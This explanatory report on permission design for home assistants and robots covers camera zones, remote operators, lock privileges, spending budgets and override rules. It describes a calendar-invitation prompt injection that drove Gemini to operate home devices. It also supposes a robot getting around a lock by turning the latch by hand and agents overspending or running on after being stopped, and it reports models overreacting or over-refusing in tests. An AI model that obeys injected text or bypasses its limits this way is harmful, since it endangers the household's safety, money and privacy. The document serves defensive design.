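The families also gave good reasons why they might never use what they had designed, the most practical being the work involved. Some imagined reviewing the robot's data every night and others every month, but several said they wouldn't own a robot that needed so much attention, and one participant would just let the company have the data. Several households that had at first kept the robot out of bedrooms and bathrooms also reconsidered when they imagined the convenience of having it clean those rooms.

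Other obstacles were social. One participant expected to feel bad about turning the robot off, and another thought some dismissive gestures would be belittling. Members of the same household disagreed about which rooms to allow, which raises the separate problem of who decides. One couple expected to get so used to the robot that they wouldn't notice if it captured private documents. These answers suggest that a limit set once, like a forbidden room, is more likely to last than one that depends on nightly reviews.

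The sample is small and far from typical. Three-quarters of the participants were White, and 14 of the 15 households included an adult with a four-year degree. Nobody took the robot home, and most participants had little or no experience of living with one, so they were guessing about long-term use. Li and colleagues mostly report proportions such as "about half", which suits interviews but can't show how common a preference is among families in general. They also did not test whether any design protects privacy. The study is best read as a list of things a permission system should be able to express.

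### Rooms, hours and parking places

A family chooses a wall-mounted camera's view when they install it, but a robot's view changes as it moves. Permission to film the hall therefore means little without rules on where the robot may stand and which way it may face. It makes sense to include those rules in the same grant.

The natural place to enforce room limits is the robot's navigation program, which holds the map and can reject any path into a forbidden room, regardless of the planner's instructions. Some planners, and perhaps remote operators, can bypass that program, so the motor controller should also stop the robot at the boundary. Closing the bedroom door is a good backup, provided the robot doesn't have permission to open it.

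Time limits are easy to state but often too crude. Participants in the Wisconsin study suggested setting active hours, or allowing the robot into certain rooms only when nobody was home. One thought the robot could usually stay off at night but wanted an app to turn it on when needed. Another felt "held hostage" by the idea of arranging family life around a robot's schedule. A rule based on whether a room is empty is closer to what people want, but the robot must not look inside to find out. A motion sensor in the room could detect whether someone is there, or the robot could stay out whenever the door is closed.

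The robot needs a place to wait between errands. The families often proposed living rooms or quiet corners, but one suggested the basement instead because the father was always in the living room. One participant said that having a robot in the room would feel strange when one wanted to be alone, even if it wasn't recording. A cautious household would choose a charging spot that faces a wall, keep the shutter closed and the microphones off while the robot is there, and call it by phone or with a button.

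Room limits do not stop a robot from seeing into a forbidden room from just outside it, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose the robot obeys the limit and waits in the hall, one metre from the open door of the 16-year-old's bedroom and facing it. The doorway is 0.8 metres wide and the far wall is four metres beyond it. By similar triangles, the robot can see a strip of that wall 0.8 × 5 ÷ 1 = 4 metres wide, which in most bedrooms is all of it. If the robot waits three metres from the door instead, the strip shrinks to 0.8 × 7 ÷ 3, or about 1.9 metres.

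The families proposed that the robot should collect nothing from a distance in "red" rooms and turn away from "yellow" ones. Turning away gives limited protection on a robot like NEO, whose two fisheye cameras capture a very wide angle. A stricter approach is for software on the robot to black out the part of each image that shows the bedroom before the image reaches the planner, the storage or anyone's phone. The software can locate that part using the doorways on the robot's map.

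Even if the robot blacks out a teenager's bedroom in its camera image, the collision software still needs that part of the image, because the teenager may walk out at any moment. Separate permissions let the navigation processor use the full view while every other program receives the blacked-out one. A single permission for the whole camera would force the household to choose between safety in the hall and privacy in the bedroom. The masking will fail if the robot misjudges its position or if a mirror shows the room from another angle, and it does not block sound. A simple extra rule would let the robot pass a private door but not wait near it.

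### Operators who look in from elsewhere

1X's NEO robot was on sale for $20,000 by October 2026 but still depended on an operator in a VR headset, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. 1X calls this service Scheduled Expert Mode and offers it for chores the robot doesn't yet know. The operator can see and hear through the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

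The company has told journalists that the owner has several controls. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that the owner schedules the sessions, which can include a list of difficult tasks for the operator. The Jerusalem Post adds that the owner can define no-go zones, that the system can blur people from the operator's view, and that operators cannot take control without the homeowner's approval. Road to VR says only that NEO can "potentially" blur people. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post that a security breach is always possible.

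1X's published terms from the launch contain none of these protections. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, covers the company's website, customer accounts and payments, and does not mention video from the robot, operators, zones or blurring. 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025), dated a day later, have no rules on operators either and refer buyers to separate Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at purchase. Those terms may well include the protections, but a family comparing robots before ordering would have to rely on interviews and marketing.

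These accounts describe approval only by the owner, not by the other adult, the 16-year-old or a babysitter who is in the kitchen when a session starts. Blurring hides a person's face if the software detects the person, but an operator can still hear the conversation and read a letter on the counter.

Operator sessions also make it hard to separate getting help from supplying training data. Jang and colleagues say that the expert guides the robot through an unknown chore, "helping NEO learn while getting the job done." According to Ynet News' *NEO*, 1X sees this mix of human and machine work as the fastest path to full autonomy. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot, and that the company says it does not sell the data or use it to profile customers. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale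 on which the robot works better for people who share more. That is probably true of the technology, but it gives the maker a reason to want broad permissions.

Robot vacuums have been involved in several privacy breaches, and Li and colleagues cite reports from 2022 and 2025. In the 2022 case, MIT Technology Review found that gig workers in Venezuela who labelled training images had posted pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 in online groups. One showed a woman on a toilet. iRobot said these were special development models, and that the people using them had signed agreements to send the company data, including video. The leak happened at a contractor, where the robot's settings no longer controlled the images. Keeping the vacuum out of the bathroom or blurring people before the images left the house would have prevented that picture.

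In the example household, an adult could let an operator help put away groceries for half an hour, in the kitchen only, with the microphones off and no data used for training. The robot should enforce these limits itself, using keys that the maker doesn't hold. Otherwise an employee, or an intruder in the maker's systems, could remove the limits. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who imagines police with a warrant ordering an operator to search a home through the robot while the owner is out shopping. This is speculation, but a robot that accepts only the household's keys would make such a search much harder.

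### What a task loses without its cameras

Narrow sensing rights can leave an assistant unable to tell a burnt dinner from a house fire. HomeLoop measures part of this problem in simulation. In each of its 20 tasks, an event such as a smoke alarm or a doorbell wakes the assistant, which has to find the cause and respond properly. The simulated house has 14 fixed cameras, eight of them available to the assistant, as well as the camera on the robot. For two models, Astra and Gemma, the researchers withheld one service at a time on three tasks each and ran every combination twice.

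In one task, the doorbell rings but nobody is there. Each model passed both runs with the house cameras and failed both runs without them. The other two camera tasks, bringing in a delivery and responding to an intruder, can't be used to judge the cameras' effect, because both models failed them every time, with or without cameras. The finding therefore rests on four failed runs of one task.

The robot could still have solved the doorbell task by unlocking and opening the front door, photographing the porch, and then closing and locking the door. ElMallah and colleagues worked out this route but did not run it. It would protect the privacy of the porch but open the house to anyone who might be standing there. For the example household, a right to look through a doorstep camera is safer than a right to open the door and look, so removing a sensing right isn't always the more restrictive choice.

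Taking away a service sometimes helped. When the researchers withheld the connection to home devices and wearables, Astra passed a task about a spilled watering can that it had failed twice, because it could no longer overreact by shutting off the water main. When they withheld the robot, Astra went from two passes to none on a task with an overheating pan, while Gemma went from one pass to two. Each model had only two runs per task in each setup, so a change of one pass could easily be chance.

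In another test, the models received no images, only a list of detected objects and people with their postures. This resembles a home setup in which the robot processes video itself and sends only the results to a planner in the cloud. Astra passed 9 of the 20 tasks, down from 12 with images, and Gemma passed 8, down from 11. Each model ran each task once per condition, and a model's two runs in the main experiment differed by as many as two passes, so a drop of three is suggestive at best. A real robot might do worse, because the simulator generated the detections from its own scene data.

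The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. Astra called emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed, because the detections did not include what the person was lying on. They also left out flames and colour. A program on the robot could add some of these details, such as "lying on a bed" or "flames on the stove", without sending the planner the picture. That would be a better first step than sending the whole video feed.

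Models do not always use the camera access they have. When an alarm sounded, Astra and two of the other models usually switched off the stove or the water within a simulated second. They sent 39 of their 40 shut-off commands before looking at any image. Other tasks barely depend on cameras. ElMallah and colleagues describe IndoorR2X, an earlier test of robots planning household chores, in which removing every detection from the house cameras left performance unchanged at 92%. A household should therefore grant camera access only for tasks that need it, rather than assume that more video always makes the assistant safer.

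HomeLoop's cameras also have privacy modes that mask people or block the image, but the assistant is allowed to override them. Taking a picture normally counts 1 point against the assistant, and an override adds 5 or 10, but the models couldn't see these values in the main tests. A mode that the planner can lift at any time is not really a permission. Instead, a rule outside the planner could grant camera access in response to an event. In one physical system that ElMallah and colleagues describe, an alert from a wearable fall detector sends a robot to the resident, and the robot uses its camera to check whether the person has fallen or is just asleep before the system calls anyone. In the example household, a similar rule could let the assistant see the kitchen for ten minutes after the smoke alarm sounds and notify both adults.

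## Opening doors and spending money

The front door and the shopping account connect the example household to people outside it. The eight action classes proposed earlier include one for opening the door and one for spending money. Both need finer divisions, because a harmless action on a lock or in a shop can be one command away from a dangerous one.

### Six rights over one lock

A household could grant six separate rights over its front-door lock: seeing whether it is locked, locking it, unlocking it once for someone at the door, unlocking it from elsewhere, setting a rule that unlocks it repeatedly, and issuing a code or key to someone else. Current products separate some of these rights and merge others.

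Many recent locks follow Matter, an open standard that lets devices from different makers work together over the home's own network. Version 1.6 came out in June 2026, according to Privacy Guides' *Connectivity Standards Alliance Releases Matter 1.6 and Product Security 1.1 Specifications* (2026). The lock commands appear in the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.2 Application Cluster Specification* (2023), and a machine-readable definition from the Connectivity Standards Alliance (2021) gives the privilege that each command needs. Set against the six rights, the privileges look like this:

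| Right | Privilege in Matter | Suggested grant for the grocery errand |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the door is locked | View | Always |
| Lock the door | Operate | After each delivery |
| Unlock it once for someone at the door | Operate | Once per delivery, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. |
| Unlock it from elsewhere | Operate | None; an adult does this by phone |
| Set a standing rule | Admin, for schedules stored in the lock | None |
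| Issue a code or key | Admin | None |

Matter requires separate privileges for reading the lock's status, issuing codes and operating the lock, and a fourth, "manage", for reading its stored log. But locking and unlocking share a privilege, so an assistant that can lock the door at night can also unlock it, unless another program between the assistant and the lock blocks the unlock command. An optional setting requires a PIN with every remote command, but it doesn't separate locking from unlocking because it applies to both.

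The standing rule is a subtler problem. Changing a schedule inside the lock takes the admin privilege, but an assistant with only the operate privilege can send an unlock command at six every evening, which the lock receives as an ordinary single command. WiFi HiFi's *Gemini for Home* describes how easily people can now create such rules by asking Google's assistant, for example, to lock the front door every night at midnight. That rule is fairly safe, although it could lock out an adult taking out the bins. A rule that unlocks the door every evening is much worse, and only a check that limits how often and until when the assistant may unlock the door can prevent it.

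Codes for other people need an end date. Matter has user types for a code that works once, a code that follows a schedule and a code that expires. The countdown on an expiring code starts when somebody first uses it, according to Matter.js, an open-source software library that reproduces the wording of version 1.5.1. If an adult gives the babysitter an expiring code on Monday and the babysitter doesn't come until Friday, the code is valid all week. A schedule with fixed hours is safer. In the Google Home app, adults can schedule a guest passcode, but a passcode without a schedule always works, which is the reverse of deny by default. An assistant that created a passcode there without changing the settings would give the guest permanent access.

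### PINs and presence checks

Google separates locking from unlocking for its voice assistant. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for device makers, requires a PIN for unlocking a door and for opening a door, garage, gate or window. Locking needs at most a yes-or-no confirmation. Including garages and gates is sensible, because a burglar can use them too, and a household rule about "the lock" could easily miss them. Matter handles garages and gates separately from door locks, as "closures". The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities* describes this category as also covering blinds and awnings.

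In a PIN check, Google Assistant first sends the unlock request to the lock maker's service, which replies that it needs a PIN. The Assistant asks the user for the PIN and sends it with a second request, and the maker's service decides whether it is right. This keeps the decision outside the assistant, as least privilege requires. Makers can also vary the check by circumstance. In Google's example, the Assistant asks for confirmation only if a key fob with a short-range NFC chip isn't near the door. This check can't establish who has the fob, only that it is there. If the adults hang the fob in the hall, the check always passes, and even if they keep it elsewhere, a robot with hands could fetch it.

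The 8-year-old may also overhear a spoken PIN. The PIN passes through the assistant on its way to the lock maker, so a planner that keeps the conversation in memory could reuse it without asking anyone. It would be better for an adult to type the code on a phone or the lock's keypad, so that the planner never receives it. Google's Home app can also store the passcode on a phone for one-tap unlocking. Anyone who can use the phone can then unlock the door, including an assistant that can operate its apps.

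For now, Google doesn't let Gemini, its newer assistant, complete any security-device action that requires a PIN. The lock maker Nuki tells customers that Google Home no longer supports voice locking or unlocking because of this limitation and the switch to Gemini. *Integrating with Google Home*, a guide from the lock maker August, still describes unlocking with a spoken PIN, so what a family can do may depend on its lock and assistant. Blocking these actions entirely is crude but reasonable for an assistant that outsiders might mislead. But it has also deprived Nuki's customers of voice locking, which Google's own rules allow without a PIN.

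PINs also need protection against repeated guessing. Matter lets a lock shut down for 1 to 255 seconds after a set number of wrong codes. If a lock shuts down for a minute after every five wrong codes, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 33 hours. That is too long for a burglar at a keypad, but not for a compromised program on the home network. Trying every six-digit code would take about 139 days. Matter also defines an alarm for reaching the wrong-code limit, and the adults should get it on their phones the first time.

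### A robot that can turn the latch

All of these checks cover only electronic commands to the lock. If the lock rejects a command, the robot can still turn the latch from inside. A planner could do this without malice, because its goal is to bring in the groceries and the latch is another way to open the door.

Besides using the latch, the robot could type a code it has seen an adult enter, speak to a smart speaker, open the garage, or ask the 8-year-old to let the driver in. It could also open the door with permission and fail to close it. The adults can switch a Matter lock to a mode that rejects remote locking and unlocking, but that affects none of these routes except perhaps the smart speaker.

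The lock's log doesn't distinguish a robot's hand from a person's either. Matter records a turn of the key, latch or handle as a "manual" operation, separate from a remote command. To find out who opened the door at 3 p.m., the adults would need the robot's own record of its arm movements, stored where the planner can't edit it.

The limit therefore has to cover the result: the front door stays shut unless the assistant has a current right to open it, whatever method it uses. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, put the general point well when they distinguish a permission, which names an interface, from an effect, which names a consequence. For this door, the household could enforce the limit as follows:

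- The program between the assistant and the lock rejects unlock commands outside the permitted hours.
- The robot's motor controller keeps the gripper at least 40 centimetres from the latch, the keypad and the handle unless the right to open the door is active. This still works when the planner bypasses the ready-made skills.
- A sensor on the door reports when it opens. If it opens without a matching right or a person at the latch, the robot stops and the adults get an alert.

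The 40-centimetre zone is the most useful of these for a robot and also the easiest to get wrong. A robot holding a broom could hit the latch from a metre away, so the controller has to count whatever the robot is holding as part of its arm. The zone also depends on the robot's estimate of its own position, and it doesn't stop the robot from pushing open a door that somebody left ajar. The sensor covers some of those gaps, but it detects an opening only after it happens. Pyo and colleagues' results support the worry that planners change routes, but this remedy is supported only by engineering argument and has not been tested on a robot.

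The errand is finished only when the sensor reports that the door is closed and the lock then reports that it is locked. Matter has an optional command that unlocks a door and locks it again after a set number of seconds. If the robot is still holding the door open when the time runs out, the bolt may extend anyway, and the lock will report "locked" while the door is open. If the confirmation of an unlock command gets lost and the assistant tries again two minutes later, it may unlock the door again after it has already locked behind the driver.

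### Keeping intruders out and letting people escape

To stop the robot from using the latch, the design should restrict the robot's arm rather than change the latch. A latch the robot can't turn, such as a stiff or covered one, might also be too hard for the 8-year-old to turn, and in a fire that could be fatal. Building codes commonly require a home's main exit door to open from the inside without a key or special knowledge.

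If the power goes out or the permission checker stops responding, the assistant should therefore lose its right to open the door, in line with deny by default, but people inside should still be able to leave. Matter's privacy mode is a good model because it stops anyone from operating the lock from the outside but doesn't stop people from leaving.

It is less clear whether the assistant should unlock the door by itself when the smoke alarm sounds. Doing so could save a child who panics at the latch or an adult with injured hands, and it could let firefighters in a minute sooner. But anyone who can set off the alarm or fake its signal could then unlock the door. Burnt toast also sets off alarms far more often than house fires do, and if the alarm sounds while the family is away, the door would be left unlocked with nobody home to notice.

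A cautious rule would start with actions that help people escape without letting anyone in. When the alarm sounds, the assistant may no longer lock the door, even under a midnight locking rule, and the robot moves out of the hallway to keep the exit clear. The assistant alerts both adults, either of whom can unlock the door by phone. It unlocks the door itself only if somebody is at home and a second, independent sensor, such as a heat detector, confirms the fire. A family with a member who can't use the latch might reasonably accept more risk of intrusion and not require the second sensor. The adults should make that choice before there is a fire.

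### What the calendar demonstration showed

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that an outsider could operate devices in someone's home by sending a calendar invitation. The invitation contained text that Google's Gemini treated as instructions when it read the user's calendar. According to Android Authority, an ordinary phrase from the user, such as "thanks", could then trigger the device action. *AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026) lists lights, shutters and boilers among the affected home devices. The researchers, who call this kind of prompt injection promptware, tested it against assistants already in public use. They described 14 scenarios, some of which involved stealing emails or starting video calls.

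Kolhe, who works for the identity-security company Okta, concludes that "calendar-reading permissions shouldn't grant actuator-control permissions." Okta has an interest in selling such controls, but the point is sound. The permission to read the calendar didn't itself grant control of the boiler. The assistant held both permissions, so text in the calendar could direct it to operate the boiler. Removing either permission would have stopped the attack on the boiler, but people want an assistant that can do both.

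A better design splits the assistant's rights between separate parts. In the example household, one program could read the calendar, emails and delivery notes but have no access to the lock, the robot or the shopping account. It would fill in a fixed form with a delivery time and a list of items, and the part of the assistant that can act would receive only that form. The form would have no field for a request in a delivery note to leave the door unlocked.

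A false note can still put a false time on the form, so the errand's limits have to contain the damage. If the assistant can open the door only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., a forged delivery time of 3 a.m. achieves nothing, but a forged time of 3 p.m. might work. Wei and Xiong prove that outside text can affect which permitted actions an assistant takes but can't add to them, provided that the system checks every action and knows its possible effects. A narrow right therefore limits what prompt injection can do but doesn't prevent it. The household could also require the robot to see a delivery on the doorstep camera before it opens the door.

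An assistant that treats the user's next friendly word, such as "thanks," as consent has no confirmation step. Consent to open a door or spend money should be a specific answer to a specific question, given on a screen or keypad that the planner can't operate.

Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and worked with the researchers to deploy fixes, according to Android Authority. Filters that detect planted instructions are useful, but it is much harder for an attacker to control a boiler through a program that has no connection to it.

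Google's PIN rule covers doors, garages, gates and windows but not shutters, lights or boilers, so it wouldn't have protected the devices on Kolhe's list. Google says Gemini can open shutters. A closed shutter may keep a burglar away from a ground-floor window, so a household might want to require a PIN to open it too.

### Five rights in a shop

Shopping divides in much the same way as the lock, from looking to making lasting changes.

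**Searching** spends no money, but it isn't entirely private. After a search for pregnancy tests, a shop may show related products to everyone who uses the account. **Filling a basket** is easy to undo. The main risk is that an adult pays for the basket without noticing what the assistant added, so the assistant's items should be labelled.

**Paying** is the first step that needs a spending limit. The adults' shopping account probably lets anyone who logs in search, fill the basket and pay with a saved card. If the shop offers no narrower login, the household can give the assistant an account with no saved card and have a separate program check the basket and then supply the payment.

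**Subscribing** authorizes future charges, which ordinary spending limits handle badly. A $12 monthly subscription fits under the $30 limit but costs $144 a year. A free trial passes any limit because it costs nothing on the day. The payment check should count every charge up to the earliest date the family can cancel, or refuse recurring payments. For groceries, refusing is easier, and the assistant can place a new order each time.

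**Changing payment details** belongs with changing safeguards, in the class of permissions that the adults never grant. An assistant that can add a card can get around a limit on the old one. The delivery address needs the same protection, because a thief who can change it can receive goods the family paid for without having the card.

### Budgets, thresholds and signed mandates

The example errand lets the assistant reorder missing items for up to $30 per order, but it doesn't limit the number of orders. With two deliveries a week, the assistant could spend $60 a week, or $3,120 a year, without breaking the rule. It could also split a $45 order into two orders of $22.50. The household also needs a budget for a period, such as $40 a week, and each order's total should include delivery fees and tips. Eggs and flour for $28 come to $33.99 with a $5.99 delivery fee, which is over the $30 limit.

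Limits on merchants help if they are specific enough. "Only the usual supermarket" works for a shop that sells its own goods, but on a marketplace with thousands of sellers, the rule must also name the seller. Either rule should exclude gift cards, since many supermarkets sell them and a thief can spend them like cash. For the grocery errand, the best limit is probably to let the assistant buy only items that the family ordered and didn't receive.

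A confirmation threshold is the amount above which an adult has to approve a purchase. If it is too low, the adults will tire of the requests and stop reading them. The amount alone is also a poor guide to risk. Wei and Xiong would require fresh human approval for any spending that cannot practically be reversed. An order that the family can cancel until the shop packs it might be exempt, but a gift card should need approval at any price. Each request should show the shop, the items, the full cost, the address and whether the charge repeats.

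These limits need to reach whoever takes the payment. Wei and Xiong describe how a precise instruction loses its restrictions as it passes between systems. In a shop, "replace the missing eggs, up to $30" becomes "this assistant may use the account", and then "this card is valid", so none of the systems checks that the assistant is buying eggs.

A signed payment mandate is meant to send the buyer's restrictions along with the payment. An adult's phone holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement such as "the assistant may pay this supermarket up to $30 for items missing from Tuesday's order, until Friday at 8 p.m." The shop or the payment company can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one word has been changed. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with two main kinds of mandate for buyers, who can sign conditions in advance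 for purchases made while they are away or approve an exact basket and price. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched the same month, takes a related approach, in which a payment company issues a token restricted to one seller, a maximum amount and a time period.

The grocery errand needs the first kind of mandate, because nobody knows in advance what will be missing. This kind is riskier, since the assistant fills in the details. A valid signature proves that the adult's phone approved the conditions, but not that the adult read them or that the eggs were missing. The phone should therefore sign only after the adult unlocks it, and the assistant should never hold the signing key. A mandate alone can't track how much of the $30 is left, so somebody has to keep count.

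### Two agents and one balance

Keeping count is harder when more than one program can spend. Wei and Xiong write that two agents "each permitted one purchase will buy two." If the household adds a second agent that orders pantry items when they run low, and each agent may spend $30, together they can spend $60 without either exceeding its limit.

Both agents can still overspend even if they share the same $30 balance. Suppose the grocery agent has a $22 order and the pantry agent an $18 order, and both check the balance in the same second. Each finds $30 available and pays, so the household spends $40. This happens because each agent checks the balance and changes it in separate steps, and the other agent can act on the old figure in between.

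The remedy is to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The grocery agent asks for $22, and the ledger, the program that holds the balance, sets that amount aside and leaves $8. When the pantry agent asks for $18 a moment later, the ledger refuses. The ledger keeps to one rule at all times:

*money spent + money reserved ≤ limit*

Paying turns a reservation into spending and leaves the total of the two unchanged. If the shop charges only $20.50 because one item was out of stock, the ledger releases the other $1.50, which brings the available balance to $9.50. Wei and Xiong prove that total spending can't exceed the limit under this rule, however many agents share the balance and however their requests are timed. The proof assumes that every payment goes through the ledger and that the ledger counts each purchase once. They haven't measured the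 method in use.

Lost replies are the main practical difficulty. If the grocery agent pays and gets no answer, the order may or may not have gone through. Wei and Xiong count the money as spent until somebody finds out, which is safe but can block the budget for an evening. Each purchase also carries a label that stays the same when the agent tries again, so the shop can recognise the repeat and avoid a second order. The label has to identify the purchase itself, for instance "eggs missing on Tuesday", because if the planner starts afresh and invents a new label, the shop will treat the repeat as a new order. The two agents could also each order the same eggs under different labels. The ledger would keep their spending within $30 but would not prevent the duplicate order.

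When the ledger itself is unreachable, the agents should stop buying. For groceries, the cost of that is small.

A limit for each errand has the same flaw as a limit for each agent. Four errands with $30 each allow $120, and someone misusing the assistant could divide one large purchase among several errands. Wei and Xiong propose that all errands draw on one rolling budget for the person who grants the rights. In the example household, this could be the $40 weekly budget, with a maximum of $30 for any one delivery. The same method can limit door openings. If the household allows one opening per delivery, the first agent to reserve it gets it, and the second has to ask.

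The robot can also spend money with its hands. If an adult leaves a tablet on the kitchen counter logged in to a shop, the robot can order by tapping the screen, and the order never reaches the household's ledger. It helps if the bank also enforces the limit, by issuing a separate card number and declining charges beyond a total of $40 a week, and if that is the only card saved in the shop. Adults may also leave their own bank cards on the counter. Those cards need a physical rule, and the simplest is to forbid the robot to pick up wallets and bank cards.

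## Who may override the assistant in a shared home

The adults in the example household set the $30 limit and the delivery hours, but they aren't the only people who will tell the robot what to do. The 16-year-old may want it out of a bedroom, the babysitter may want it to stand still, and the adults may disagree with each other. An *override* is an instruction that changes what the assistant is doing or what it may do. There are six kinds:

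| Override | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends a movement or task already under way | The babysitter shouts "stop" as the arm swings towards the 8-year-old |
| Refuse | Turns down an action before it starts | The 16-year-old tells the robot not to carry their laptop |
| Narrow | Lets a task continue within tighter limits | A guest asks the robot to unpack the bags without filming the table |
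| Widen | Adds an action, room, amount or time that the current permission doesn't cover | An adult approves a $38 order |
| Take over | Puts a person in direct control of the robot | An adult steers it from a phone |
| Change the rules | Alters a standing permission or somebody's account | An adult gives the babysitter an account |

The wording of an instruction doesn't reliably show whether it restricts or widens what the assistant may do. "Stop locking the door at midnight" sounds restrictive but leaves the house unlocked all night, and "stop that noise" may refer to the smoke alarm. An instruction should count as stopping, refusing or narrowing only if it leaves the door, the money, the safeguards and other people's rights as well protected as before. Taking manual control usually widens what the assistant can do, because a person at the controls can make the arm do things the planner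 would not, so the household's limits must apply to that person too.

### Why anyone present should be able to stop the robot

There is a good case for an asymmetry in which anyone present may stop, refuse or narrow an action, but only some people may widen one, take over or change the rules. It rests on four premises:

1. The person beside the robot is often the first to notice a danger and the most likely to be hurt by it.
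2. There may be no time to check who that person is, and a delivery driver has no account to check.
3. A mistaken stop usually costs less than a mistaken widening. Groceries can sit in the hall for ten minutes, but nobody can undo a stranger's entry.
4. Stopping gives a person no new power. Someone who imitates an adult's voice to stop the robot gets a motionless robot, not an open door.

If all four premises hold, the household should let anyone, even a stranger, stop the robot, but should ask for proof of identity before letting anyone expand its permissions. The premise about cost is the weakest because it is only usually true.

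Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, suggest letting anyone physically near a device use its basic functions without logging in, just as anyone near a light switch can flip it. That rule suits a lamp. On a robot with an arm, it should cover the stop button, but the robot's other functions need more protection.

The stop should also work without the planner. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models controlling a simulated household robot. Changing or stopping an action after a correction was one of the models' strongest skills, with an average pass rate of about 88%, but they still failed roughly one time in eight. The test mostly covers corrections from the person who made the request, so it doesn't establish that a model would stop for a guest. A physical button and a simple speech detector,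 both connected directly to the motor controller, would be more dependable.

Stopping the arm isn't always enough, because the assistant may have started other programs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent supervising them. If the babysitter stops the grocery errand, any order the assistant is about to place should pause too.

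### Three hard cases

**A child who keeps stopping the robot.** The 8-year-old discovers that shouting "stop" freezes the robot and does it eleven times while the milk gets warm. It is safer to obey every stop and make restarting harder, because the twelfth shout may come when the child's fingers are in a cupboard door. Zeng and Roesner suggest that an app could limit how often someone flicks lights on and off, but stops should not be limited in this way. Instead, after the third stop in ten minutes, for example, the robot could stay where it is until an adult restarts it. The child can still ruin the errand, but that is better than the robot ignoring a stop that could prevent an injury.

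An alarmed guest might stop the robot as it brings an injector to an adult having a severe allergic reaction. The adult could die if the stop is a mistake, but the guest may be right to intervene. In Kim and colleagues' safety tests, the models' most common failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without fetching a responsible adult.

The household can set "stop" to halt the robot's arm and wheels but not its messages. An emergency call then continues, the other adult still gets an alert, and the robot says aloud what it was bringing. Only the patient or an adult of the household can cancel the call. A resident with a known allergy could also agree in advance that the physical button will halt delivery of an injector but a guest's voice command will not.

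An abuser could lock a partner out of their own home by telling the assistant not to open the door for them. Because this instruction reduces what the assistant does, it would be allowed under a careless version of the rule that restricting the assistant takes less authority than expanding what it may do.

Override rules have to distinguish between limiting the robot and limiting a person. Anyone may tell the robot to keep away from them or leave their belongings alone. Removing another resident's ability to enter or leave the home, or to stop the robot, is a change to the rules however the request is phrased, and one adult acting alone shouldn't be able to do that to another. An ordinary door key that works whatever the assistant does is a useful backup.

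### Whose rights the assistant should use

An 8-year-old asks a robot to open the front door. The robot is logged in with an adult's account, which has permission to open the door. If the robot checks only that account's permissions, it opens the door for the child.

This is another instance of the confused deputy problem. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example, in which a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in a protected system folder. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that folder named it as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

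Language models are especially prone to following instructions from people who lack the authority to give them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an agent in this position should act with the user's permissions instead of its own higher ones. That would stop the child, but it would also let the assistant do everything an adult may do whenever an adult asks. A stricter rule gives each request only the rights that the requester and the assistant both have:

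*rights for a request = requester's rights ∩ assistant's rights*

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets. In the example household, the assistant may open the door between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. and may never delete the lock's log. Suppose the adults also let the 16-year-old open the door at any hour. The rule then gives these results:

- The 8-year-old asks for the door at 3 p.m. The assistant has the right but the child doesn't, so it refuses.
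- The 16-year-old asks at 3 p.m. Both have the right, so it opens the door.
- The 16-year-old asks at midnight. The assistant has no right at that hour, so the 16-year-old has to open the door by hand.
- An adult asks the assistant to delete the log. The adult may do so in the lock's app, but not through the assistant.

The last result is useful when the "adult" is really somebody imitating an adult's voice.

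The same rule covers longer chains of requests. One of Wei and Xiong's principles is that passing on authority can only reduce it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) describes this as an established constraint, under which the last agent in a chain can have only the authority that every earlier link allows. Suppose the babysitter may use the robot only for lights and carrying, and asks it to have the shopping agent buy snacks. The shopping agent has $30 to spend, but it buys nothing because the babysitter has no authority to spend money.

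Standing errands are less straightforward, because they run on an adult's authority while other people talk to the robot. If the 8-year-old says that the delivery driver has arrived, the robot might open the door even though the child didn't ask it to. Wei and Xiong's principle here is "Context informs; grants authorize." The child's remark can prompt the robot to check the doorstep camera, but the robot should open the door only if the errand's own conditions are met. Similarly, if the child says the chocolate is missing, the robot should check the bags against the order before it buys more.

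A planner can't be trusted to apply these rules by itself. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models instructions from simulated office workers with different levels of authority. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when the workers' requests agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 86% to 62%.

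In another test by Yang and colleagues, models guarded confidential records while people without access repeatedly asked for them, sometimes falsely claiming authorization. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. These were text-only office tasks, but an 8-year-old at home could also keep repeating a request. The researchers recommend checks outside the model and explicit rules that base authority on ownership, delegation and consent. They warn against relying on seniority alone.

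### When the assistant can't tell who is speaking

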